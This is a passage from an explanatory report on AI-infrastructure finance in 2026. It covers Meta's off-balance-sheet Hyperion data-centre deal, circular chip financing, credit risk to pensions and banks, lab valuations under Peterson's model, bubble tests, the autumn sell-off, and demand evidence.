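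The ECB counted more than $4 trillion in the same month. Its sample adds Anthropic to the Fed's seven companies, and Lichtenberg notes that the two central banks also used different methods. Anthropic has signed large contracts for computing power, including one with Microsoft, but there is no good reason to attribute the whole difference to Anthropic. The money it owes Microsoft stays within the group, so a total that counts their contract as a commitment overstates what the eight companies together owe to everyone else.

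Meta's commitments of this kind are much larger than its ordinary debt. At the end of March 2026, Meta (2026) reported $58.75 billion of bonds, $182.88 billion of leases that had not started and $237.67 billion of other contracts it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centres. The leases and other contracts add up to about $420 billion, the figure in the title of Webull's *Meta Platforms Has $420 Billion in Hidden Debt, and It’s Growing* (2026). Meta publishes both numbers in the notes to its accounts, so "hidden" is too strong, and "debt" is a doubtful word for an order of servers that Meta will receive and use. But the commitments are growing fast. By the end of June the leases alone had reached $278.99 billion, according to BTW Media (2026), and Meta signed about $68 billion more in July.

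### How Meta built Hyperion without borrowing for it

Meta's joint venture with Blue Owl Capital is the best documented of these deals. The venture owns the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, whose $27 billion cost covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. According to Meta (2025), when the two companies set up the venture in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl put in about $7 billion in cash for an 80% stake. Meta contributed land and half-finished construction, kept 20%, and received about $3 billion back.

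Slashdot (2026) identifies the borrower as Beignet Investor, a holding company that owns Blue Owl's share of the joint venture, rather than Meta or the venture itself. Its bonds had an A+ rating, well inside investment grade, and yielded 6.58%. The investment firm PIMCO bought some of them, and Fortune (2025) reports that the asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion.

The bondholders will be paid from Meta's rent. Meta has agreed to lease the whole site from 2029, initially for four years, with options to stay for up to 20. It owes about $12.31 billion for those first four years. The bondholders lent roughly $26 billion at 6.58%, so interest comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or $6.8 billion over four years. Even if they received every dollar of the rent, only about $5.5 billion would go towards repaying the loan itself. If Meta then moved out, they would still be owed more than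 $20 billion, with a claim on an enormous building in rural Louisiana.

Meta therefore guaranteed the value of the site for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions are met, it has to pay any shortfall between the site's value at that time and an agreed threshold, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. For example, if the threshold has fallen to $24 billion when Meta leaves and the site is worth $15 billion, Meta would pay $9 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits this guarantee with setting off a bidding war among lenders.

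Meta puts its maximum possible loss on Hyperion at $45.99 billion. Very little of that was on its balance sheet in March 2026.

| Part of Meta's exposure | Amount | When it reaches Meta's balance sheet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its 20% stake | $2.37 billion | Already there, as an investment |
| Its remaining share of building costs | About $3.3 billion | As Meta pays it, as a larger investment |
| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | When the leases start, in 2029 |
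| Guarantee of the site's value | About $28 billion, falling over time | When Meta thinks it will probably have to pay |

American accounting rules allow this because a company has to include a venture like Hyperion in its own accounts only if the company meets two conditions. It must stand to gain or lose significantly from the venture, and it must have the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance. Meta could lose $45.99 billion, so it plainly has a lot at stake. But it argues that it lacks the power because the most important activity is finding new tenants or buyers for the site, which it doesn't control.

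This accounting treatment may well seem odd, since Meta designed the data centre, is managing its construction and will occupy all of it. In The Wall Street Journal, the journalist Jonathan Weil called some of Meta's assumptions implausible. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted the treatment but listed it as a "critical audit matter", a label for judgements that are especially difficult to audit. Deep Quarry and McKenna (2026) caution in *Beyond the hype* against reading the label as an accusation, since auditors use it for complex matters whether or not the accounting is aggressive.

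BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing", because a company pays rent later instead of capex now, while most of the debt stays on someone else's books. Companies' quarterly capex figures therefore understate how much they are building. Meta has since used the same structure with BlackRock in El Paso, Texas. It again keeps 20%, leases the site for four years at a time and guarantees its value. The deal includes $12.5 billion of debt.

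If AI needs less computing power than Meta expects, the company can leave the building after four years and pay whatever the guarantee requires. This payment will be small if land and power in Louisiana have kept their value. But if every hyperscaler wants to leave its data centres at the same time, the buildings will be worth much less, and the companies will owe the most on their guarantees when they can least afford to pay.

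### When a supplier pays for its own sales

In circular financing, the chipmaker takes the same risk that Meta takes at Hyperion. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $6 billion of profit, ignoring tax and other costs, but has $4 billion less cash than before.

If the lab later fails, the chipmaker loses the $4 billion it spent on production. The larger danger is that investors may overvalue the chipmaker based on the first year's accounts, which look the same whether or not the lab succeeds. If they value it at 25 times its yearly profit, the extra $6 billion in profit adds $150 billion to its market value. That valuation assumes similar sales every year, which will happen only if the lab starts to earn the money itself or the chipmaker keeps funding the lab.

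Suppliers commonly help customers pay for what they buy. A tractor maker that lends a farmer the price of a tractor expects to be repaid from the harvest. The sale reflects real demand because people outside the deal buy the grain. The sale would overstate demand if the farmer had no crop to sell, no bank would lend on similar terms, and the tractor maker had to lend more each year to cover the last loan.

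By that standard, the same financing can mean different things at different labs. Anthropic has thousands of large customers and comes close to covering its costs, so a chipmaker that finances it is offering something close to ordinary supplier credit. OpenAI has real revenue too, but its recent losses are about as large as its sales, so a supplier's money also helps pay costs that customers don't cover. In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, an ECB analysis that Lichtenberg quotes, Puga (2026) warns that circular deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider".

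Nvidia's direct investment in its customers can't account for most of its revenue. By Francis's count, its stakes in them grew by about $92 billion in the year to July 2026, partly because shares it already held rose in price. Even if Nvidia had paid cash for the whole increase and its customers had spent all of that money on Nvidia chips, the amount would be about a fifth of a year's sales at Nvidia's latest rate. That is still a lot for a company whose share price depends on rapid growth.

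Guarantees could account for more, because they let a supplier support purchases without paying anything at first. A small cloud company might borrow $800 million against $1 billion of chips if the chipmaker guarantees that the chips will be worth at least $400 million after three years. If they then sell for $150 million, the chipmaker pays $250 million. Old chips are most likely to be that cheap during a glut of computing power, when the chipmaker will also be selling fewer new ones. It would therefore have to pay out on its guarantees in the same year that its profits fell.

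Nvidia's largest known promise is its $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI. In November 2026, the company said it would be more selective about such support, which limits new risks but doesn't cancel guarantees it has already signed. The change will also test how much demand for chips depends on Nvidia's support. If small cloud companies can still buy chips with money from lenders who have no stake in selling them, the support was mostly a convenience, but if their orders fall sharply, it was sustaining part of the market.

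### From a missed payment to a pension fund

Suppose a lab runs out of money and stops paying a small cloud company for computing power. The cloud company has a data centre that cost $10 billion. It paid $1.5 billion itself and borrowed $6.5 billion from senior lenders, who have the first claim on the site. It borrowed the other $2 billion from junior lenders, who are repaid only after the senior lenders and charge more interest for the risk. Without the lab's payments, the company can't pay the interest, and the lenders force a sale.

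| Who put up the money | Amount | Loss if the site sells for $8 billion | Loss if it sells for $6 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud company's shareholders | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Junior lenders | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Senior lenders | $6.5 billion | None | $0.5 billion |

A guarantee shifts some of the loss from the lenders to the guarantor's shareholders. If a chipmaker or hyperscaler had promised to cover the first $2 billion of any shortfall to the lenders, a sale at $6 billion would cost its shareholders $2 billion and the lenders only $0.5 billion.

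The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies hold the riskier debt from such projects. Business development companies are investment funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses. Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money that private credit funds lend, so when a lab misses a payment on a data centre, the loss can pass through several contracts and leave savers with slightly smaller pensions or an insurer with less capital.

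These losses would mostly arrive slowly. Private credit funds usually lock in their investors' money for about four to eight years, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, so investors can't rush to withdraw it as bank depositors can. Business development companies are under more pressure. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's findings, their prices have fallen recently, more money is leaving than coming in, and funds are limiting withdrawals. The average private loan to an AI company lasts less than five years, so many borrowers will have to refinance long before their data centres are paid off.

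Banks are exposed mostly through other lenders. The largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, the special companies that own AI projects, private credit vehicles and utilities. That is the amount at stake, not a forecast of losses, and some of it is owed by companies as strong as Microsoft. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion. But BIS points out that banks also give the project companies funding lines, which are promises to lend on request. A project that couldn't renew its bonds would draw on its line, so the bank would be lending more to a borrower that other lenders had just turned down.

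It may take a long time to find out who has lost what. Barr warned that such opacity makes sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which insurer holds the bad loans may sell their shares in all insurers.

### How close is the parallel with subprime?

The ECB compared AI debt with the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis. In December 2007, Citigroup said it would move $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet to avoid forced sales. The ECB thinks something similar could happen to the hyperscalers, but gradually, as leases start and guarantees come due. Their debts would then look larger and their credit ratings would suffer.

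It also finds similarities in credit ratings that bond investors may not fully believe, in the growth of lending outside the banks, and in loans that outlast what they paid for. Whether a loan does so depends on what the money bought. A 20-year bond that pays for chips will outlast them by more than a decade. Hyperion's bonds pay for buildings and power equipment, which should last much longer, although a building designed around Meta's AI servers may not suit anyone else.

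The best reason for calm is that the main borrowers make a great deal of money, whereas many subprime borrowers could keep up their payments only while house prices rose and someone would refinance them. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, Meta's operations brought in $32.2 billion and it paid $284 million in interest, not counting interest it added to the cost of its construction projects. It held about $81 billion in cash and securities, more than it owed on all its bonds. Its lease and contract commitments are far larger than that, but they fall due over many years. About $42 billion of the contract commitments are due in the rest of 2026 and $48 billion in 2027.

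Banks are also stronger than they were in 2007. American banks hold close to a record amount of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders suffer, and the Fed judged the system sound and resilient. The ECB thinks euro-area banks could withstand a fall in the value of AI-related assets, because their direct exposure is small and they have plenty of capital and cash. It adds that they could still lose money through their links with other lenders.

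Even so, people who trade in these markets have become more worried. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 market contacts in September and October what could shake the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months, 87% named AI, up from half of the 20 it asked in the spring. These surveys are small, and the respondents' worries about AI also included share prices and cyberattacks.

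On this evidence, a banking crisis like that of 2008 looks unlikely. The hyperscalers have promised to pay rent and cover losses on so many projects that their shareholders would bear much of the loss if those projects disappointed. Lenders to the smaller cloud companies and to the labs have less protection, especially where there is no guarantee. The guarantees themselves depend on the profits of a few companies, and some of those profits now come from renting computing power to labs that pay partly with investors' money.

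## What do the share prices assume?

Lenders mostly need AI companies to survive, but shareholders need them to grow. An investor can estimate how much growth a share price requires by working backwards from the price to the revenue that would justify it. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, did this for the two largest AI labs using their spring funding rounds, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

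### From a price back to revenue

Peterson treats a company as worth the cash it will generate over the next ten years plus the cash it will generate after that, all discounted to today:

V = R₁m₁/(1 + r) + R₂m₂/(1 + r)² + … + R₁₀m₁₀/(1 + r)¹⁰ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/((r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰)

V is the valuation, R is each year's revenue, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate after year ten. The cash margin, m, is the share of revenue left after running costs, taxes and capex. The last term is the formula D/(r − g) again, applied to the cash that arrives after year ten.

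In the main case, investors require a return of 15% a year. Revenue grows at a steady rate for ten years, then by 2% a year, and the cash margin rises evenly from −10% to 25%. OpenAI starts with annualized revenue of $24 billion and Anthropic with $47 billion. The valuations and starting revenues come from company announcements, and Peterson chose the other numbers.

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumes revenue of $1.47 trillion in year ten. No company yet takes in $1 trillion a year. At a 25% margin, $1.47 trillion of revenue would produce $367 billion of cash a year. The cash arriving after year ten would be worth $712 billion today, and the first ten years contribute the other $253 billion.

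The first row of the table is Peterson's main case. The other rows change the discount rate, the final margin or both. The last column compares the two labs' combined revenue with a hypothetical $5 trillion of worldwide customer spending on AI software and services in 2036.

| Discount rate | Final cash margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten | Both, as a share of $5 trillion |
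| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | 56% |
| 15% | 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion | 24% |
| 10% | 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | 15% |

The required revenue in the first row is almost four times that in the last, for the same two companies at the same prices. The discount rate matters more than the margin because about three quarters of the value comes from cash generated after year ten. For every dollar of cash a lab generates in year ten, the cash it generates after that is worth $1.94 today at a 15% discount rate and $4.92 at 10%.

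The bottom row looks optimistic. Peterson compares the margins with those of two established companies. ServiceNow, which sells business software, turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after capex, or 19.7% after subtracting the value of the shares it paid to staff. For Accenture, a consulting firm, the figure was 15.6%, or 12.6% after the same subtraction. A lab with a 40% margin would beat both while still paying to train new models. The 10% discount rate also looks low. It is about five percentage points above the yield on ten-year American government bonds, which is a small extra return given the risk that the company may not exist in ten years.

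The market would have to grow, but not implausibly fast. The research firm Gartner, which Peterson cites, expects spending on AI software and services to reach about $1.04 trillion in 2026. Growth of 17% a year would bring that to $5 trillion by 2036. The two labs' combined annualized revenue of about $118 billion is roughly 11% of Gartner's total, though Gartner's categories differ from Peterson's and may count some money twice. The labs would therefore have to gain a little market share to reach the revenue in the bottom row, and take more than half of all customer spending to reach that in the top row. Whether they could hold such a large share depends on competition between model makers.

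Ordinary subscriptions would supply little of this. Peterson imagines 200 million people paying for chatbots and companies paying for 100 million staff accounts, which would bring OpenAI about $53 billion a year. In the main case, customers who pay by usage would have to supply the remaining amount, nearly $1.27 trillion. Peterson suggests that investors may also be counting on advertising, royalties on drugs, or stakes in companies that use AI. But even a consulting business as large as Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash OpenAI needs in year ten.

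Both labs are ahead of the revenue path in the main case. Anthropic's path reaches $66 billion in May 2027, and its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were already running at $68 billion a year. But doubling the starting revenue lowers the revenue needed in year ten by only 2–3%, because so much of the value comes later. Early losses have a larger effect. The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected its free cash flow to total minus $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. Peterson spread that loss over the first five years of the calculation, and the revenue OpenAI needs rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

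The headline valuations may be too high. Investors in private funding rounds often buy shares with special protections, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate a company's value. Some of these investors also profit from selling computing power to the lab. Even if the true values are a quarter lower, the two labs still need revenue of $982 billion and $1.09 trillion in the main case.

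### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, which let a much wider group of investors buy its shares. It priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). That was more than 50% above its May valuation. With a $1.5 trillion valuation and a starting revenue of $68 billion, Peterson's formula gives required revenue of about $2.3 trillion in year ten under the main assumptions, and about $600 billion under the most favourable ones.

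The offering raised a record $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion before fees went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares (Anthropic, 2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so about a fifth of the money came from companies that benefit when AI labs spend more. The rest came from investors without such an obvious motive besides making money on the shares, so the price is better evidence than one set mainly by suppliers.

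EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that trading began on 19 November at $111.50 a share. At that price the company was worth about $2 trillion. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). A fall below the offer price usually looks bad, because the banks tend to set that price a little under what they expect the shares to fetch. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) found no clear cause for the drop on 24 November. By 4 December the price had recovered to $91.88, according to EconoTimes, after an 11% gain on a day when most AI shares fell.

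Anthropic's market value ranged from about $2 trillion to less than $1.4 trillion within four trading days. Small changes of opinion can cause a swing this large. With a 9% discount rate, D/(r − g) falls by the same proportion if expected growth drops from 6% to about 4.6%. The public also bought only about 6% of the company, so a fairly small group of traders set the price for all of it. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reports that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers stayed positive. The offer price shows that investors were willing to pay for a very large future business, but a few weeks of trading can't show whether they were right.

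### How expensive are AI shares compared with those of 2000?

A company's value divided by its annual revenue is a quick measure of how much growth investors expect. The best comparison from the dot-com boom is Cisco, which sold networking equipment for the internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. The table uses recent revenue converted to a yearly rate, except for Cisco, where it uses revenue for the financial year that ended in July 2000.

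| Company and date | Value | Annual revenue | Value divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 35.5 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Anthropic at its offer price, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Nvidia at its record value, autumn 2026 | $5.7 trillion | $463 billion | 12 |
| Cisco, March 2000 | About $555 billion | About $19 billion | 29 |

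Nvidia, which has Cisco's old role as the main equipment supplier, was less than half as expensive by this measure. The gap was wider relative to profit. Cisco's value was about 200 times its yearly profit. Nvidia kept more than half of its revenue as profit in 2025, and at that margin its record value was less than 25 times profit. This is reassuring only if the profit lasts. Nvidia's sales come from other companies' capex, and if its profit halved, the same share price would be twice as high relative to profit.

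The labs' ratios are closer to Cisco's. The labs are much less profitable than Cisco was, but they are growing much faster. Cisco's revenue rose by a little over half in that financial year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. Peterson warns that the labs' ratios are only a rough guide, since annualized revenue is not audited and the labs count sales through partners differently.

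### Statistical tests for a bubble

Some economists look for bubbles in the way prices move, which avoids having to forecast profits. The most widely used test, which central banks also run, comes from Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. It starts from a simple equation:

change in y = α + β × (previous y) + noise

Here y is a measure such as the logarithm of a share index, or the ratio of prices to dividends. If β is zero, y wanders at random, as it roughly should in an efficient market. If β is positive, y rises faster the higher it gets, which statisticians call explosive growth. If β is 0.02, for example, an extra 10 points on y adds 0.2 points to the next month's rise. The test estimates β over many periods with different start and end dates, and signals a bubble when the strongest result is stronger than random wandering would normally produce.

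Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that this test can mistake a technology boom for a bubble. They simulated markets with no bubble, in which a new technology raised dividend growth for some years before the effect faded. Fair prices accelerated as the years of fastest growth came closer. The test should have given a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it gave one in 93% when they applied it to prices and in all of them when they applied it to the ratio of prices to dividends.

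They then tried to remove the technology's effect from real prices. They used an earlier period to estimate how share prices moved with productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents, then subtracted that part and tested the rest for explosive growth. For the dot-com boom, they still found it from December 1999 to March 2000, just before the crash. For AI shares between 2020 and 2025, they found none in the index, though Tesla and Apple still showed some signs of it individually.

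This is the best statistical evidence against an AI price bubble, but it has a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues count investment in information technology as part of the fundamentals, and a bubble can itself cause companies to invest too much. If it has, the adjustment removes some of the bubble along with the technology's effect. They acknowledge this and say that their result doesn't prove speculation is absent. Their data also end before the price rises and falls of 2026.

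Another recent paper, *Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance*, applied a related test to twelve technology and chip companies. It dates bubbles in TSMC from September 2025 and in Micron from October 2025, both still under way when the data ended. But the paper's explanation for Micron is that its memory chips had become scarce and essential to AI. A shortage raises expected profits, so the test may have classed a justified price rise as a bubble.

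In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied 40 episodes in which an American industry's shares had more than doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares then crashed by at least 40% within the next two years. Yet average returns after the run-ups were not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept rising. For example, if 21 industries lost 40% and the other 19 gained 65%, an investor with equal amounts in all 40 would make about 10%.

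This result supports both Fama's claim that a steep rise alone isn't reason enough to sell and Shiller's claim that it makes a crash more likely. Crashes were more common when prices were volatile and companies were issuing many new shares. In 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, a rocket company that also makes AI models, held the two largest share sales in history within six months of each other. By this standard, AI shares look unusually likely to crash, but 40 episodes are too few to estimate the probability precisely.

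Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", including in the valuations of some private labs. They propose combining five kinds of evidence, including cash-flow valuations, tests for explosive prices and measures of hype, but they don't carry out the combined test or present new estimates. Their conclusion is a sensible reading of other people's research, but it deserves less weight than the subtitle's "multi-method evaluation" might suggest.

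### How rational prices can rise and then fall

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that a boom and bust can happen without anyone making a mistake. At first, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, and this uncertainty can make shares more valuable.

For example, the share that pays $4 next year is worth $100 at a 9% discount rate if investors are sure that payments will grow 5% a year. If they instead think growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the share is worth $67 in the first case and $200 in the second, an average of $133. Expected growth is still 5%, but the price is a third higher because 7% growth would add $100 to the share's value and 3% growth would reduce it by only $33. If investors later learn that growth will be 5%, the price falls back to $100.

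Pástor and Veronesi give a second reason why share prices could fall. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning others. Once the whole economy adopts it, its risks affect nearly everything investors own, so they require a higher return and will pay less for shares. Prices can therefore fall because the technology has succeeded. This could apply to AI, since AI companies now make up a large part of ordinary pension portfolios. On a price chart, a fall of this kind looks almost the same as the end of a true bubble.

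### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Chip shares were already falling by 19 October, when CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) noted that chipmakers were still reporting record profits. The wider market had its first sharp fall on 5 November, two days after Democrats won control of Congress. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, leaving it 11.9% below its October record, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors feared new limits on data centres, a policy many voters had supported.

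The pattern of losses that day fits this explanation. AMD, a chip designer, lost 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2% to 4%. A limit on building would reduce chip designers' sales, but it would also save the hyperscalers money.

Prices partly recovered, then fell again in the week to 20 November, when the Nasdaq had its worst week since 2020. Croucher lists several possible causes, including high interest rates, Anthropic's debut and the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's shares lost 23% that week, although it had just reported excellent results. After its board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the American market had its strongest week in more than a year (Troise, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). Even so, the Nasdaq was heading for its worst November since 2008 (Reuters, *Wall Street ends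 higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026).

On 4 December, reports that OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue was nearly 20% below its internal target set off another fall. Nvidia lost 7.8% and the Nasdaq 2.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia also faced other problems, including a Senate hearing the day before over smuggled chips. But more companies in the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Investors were therefore selling AI shares rather than shares in general.

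Just before the November falls, some fund managers described a simpler worry to Burton (2026, *AI bubble fears*). One, Tim Nyland, thought the growth rate of AI capital spending had peaked in the third quarter, though he still expected spending to rise. Slower growth alone could hurt chipmakers, because their share prices depend on how fast orders grow.

None of this proves that AI shares were in a bubble, because a rise in the return investors require can lower prices on its own. With 5% growth, a rise from 8% to 9% cuts D/(r − g) by a quarter, about twice the Nasdaq's fall from its October record to 4 December. A rise to about 8.4% would be enough to explain the whole fall.

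Interest rates don't explain the worst days, however. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell on both 5 November and 4 December, which should have helped share prices. On those days, investors must have expected lower profits or wanted more compensation for risk. Between the two dates, the yield rose from 4.84% to 5.02%. In the same example, adding that increase to the 8% return would cut the price by about 6%, but the Nasdaq finished only 0.5% lower. The index includes many companies besides AI firms, so this check is crude, but it suggests that good news offset much of the bad.

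The news about OpenAI was disappointing, but revenue can miss a target and still support a high valuation. In Peterson's main case, OpenAI's revenue has to reach about $36 billion by March 2027 to justify the March 2026 valuation, and at the end of November it was running at about $50 billion. If it stays there, it won't fall below what the valuation requires until early 2028.

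## Will demand grow, and who will keep the profit?

AI companies can justify their share prices only if customers buy far more AI than they do now and keep paying well above what it costs to run. Demand could grow without prices staying that high. If several companies sell equally good models, most of the benefit will go to the people who use them.

### Demand is outrunning supply

Amazon has made one of the most detailed cases for spending more. In July 2026, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS would be short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027 (Millward, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, 2026). In October, he said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast (Millward, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, 2026).

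*AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS's sales are running at $184 billion a year, so two years of 40% growth would bring them to about $360 billion. Jassy also thinks annual sales could reach $1 trillion within five to ten years (Bishop, *Andy Jassy's prediction*, 2026). That would take growth of 40% a year for five years, or 18% a year for ten.

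This is a seller's forecast, but signed contracts support it. Wallstreetcn reports that AWS's backlog, the services customers have agreed to buy but AWS hasn't yet delivered, has at least doubled in a year to $578 billion. At 40% growth, AWS would sell about $525 billion of services over the next two years. The backlog is slightly larger, but customers will use part of it after that, so Amazon still needs new orders to reach that total.

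The shortage makes demand harder to measure. AWS could sell more if it had more chips, so its sales understate what customers would buy at today's prices. But customers who fear running out of capacity may reserve more than they need, and those orders could disappear once supply catches up.

"Well over" half of AWS's AI revenue comes from inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. This is a good sign for demand because people are using the models, though they may not be paying for them.

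### Two labs are behind much of the backlog

Most of the largest contracts for computing power are to supply OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion. The count uses face values and includes optional maximums, so the labs may buy less.

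Suppliers differ in how much they depend on the two labs. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion comes from OpenAI. Amazon has $248 billion from the two labs together, which would be about 43% of AWS's backlog if the backlog included all of it. Even then, the rest of the backlog would be very large.

The labs have promised to buy much more than their own customers have promised to buy from them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Customers' commitments to Anthropic totaled about $10.8 billion in June. Business customers who pay by usage brought in about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers can cut back with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We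 must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives a later and broader total for Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion, including leases. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing, according to Sacra. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $154 billion a year, more than twice its third-quarter rate. Including an estimated $150–175 billion of payments that the total leaves out would raise the required revenue to about $180 billion a year.

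Anthropic expects to get there soon. Peterson cites a Reuters report that the company forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. The commitments look affordable if the forecast is right. But if revenue stops growing, much of the cloud companies' backlog will consist of orders from a customer that can't use them.

### Do customers pay what AI costs?

At Anthropic, customers pay far more than the cost of answering their requests. Kahn puts that cost at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.28 billion. Kahn also puts computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion, which probably includes salaries or other research costs because it exceeds Sacra's figure for Anthropic's entire computing expense in that period. Sacra's ratio of 1.72 covers computing for both research and customers. It fell from 2.08 a quarter earlier because Anthropic had bought $5 billion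 of expensive short-term capacity.

OpenAI's customers covered much less of its costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it collected from all its customers.

OpenAI may still make money on paid requests, because its costs also include training new models and serving people who use ChatGPT for free. But a lab can't stop training for long without falling behind, so in the long run its customers have to pay for research too.

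### Better models, but modest gains for most firms

The best reason to expect demand to keep growing is that models keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a month of full-time work in about ten months.

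The growth trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

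Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. They did worse on METR's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

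The time it takes to check a model's work affects how much a company will pay for it. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours and costs $1,000. A model attempts it for $50 and succeeds half the time. If the employee can check the result in one hour, the attempt and the check cost $150. Half the time the employee then has to do the whole task, so the average cost is $650. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to $1,150, and the company is better off without AI.

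Evidence from whole companies is much weaker than evidence from tests. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. But Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimated in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4% at European firms. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

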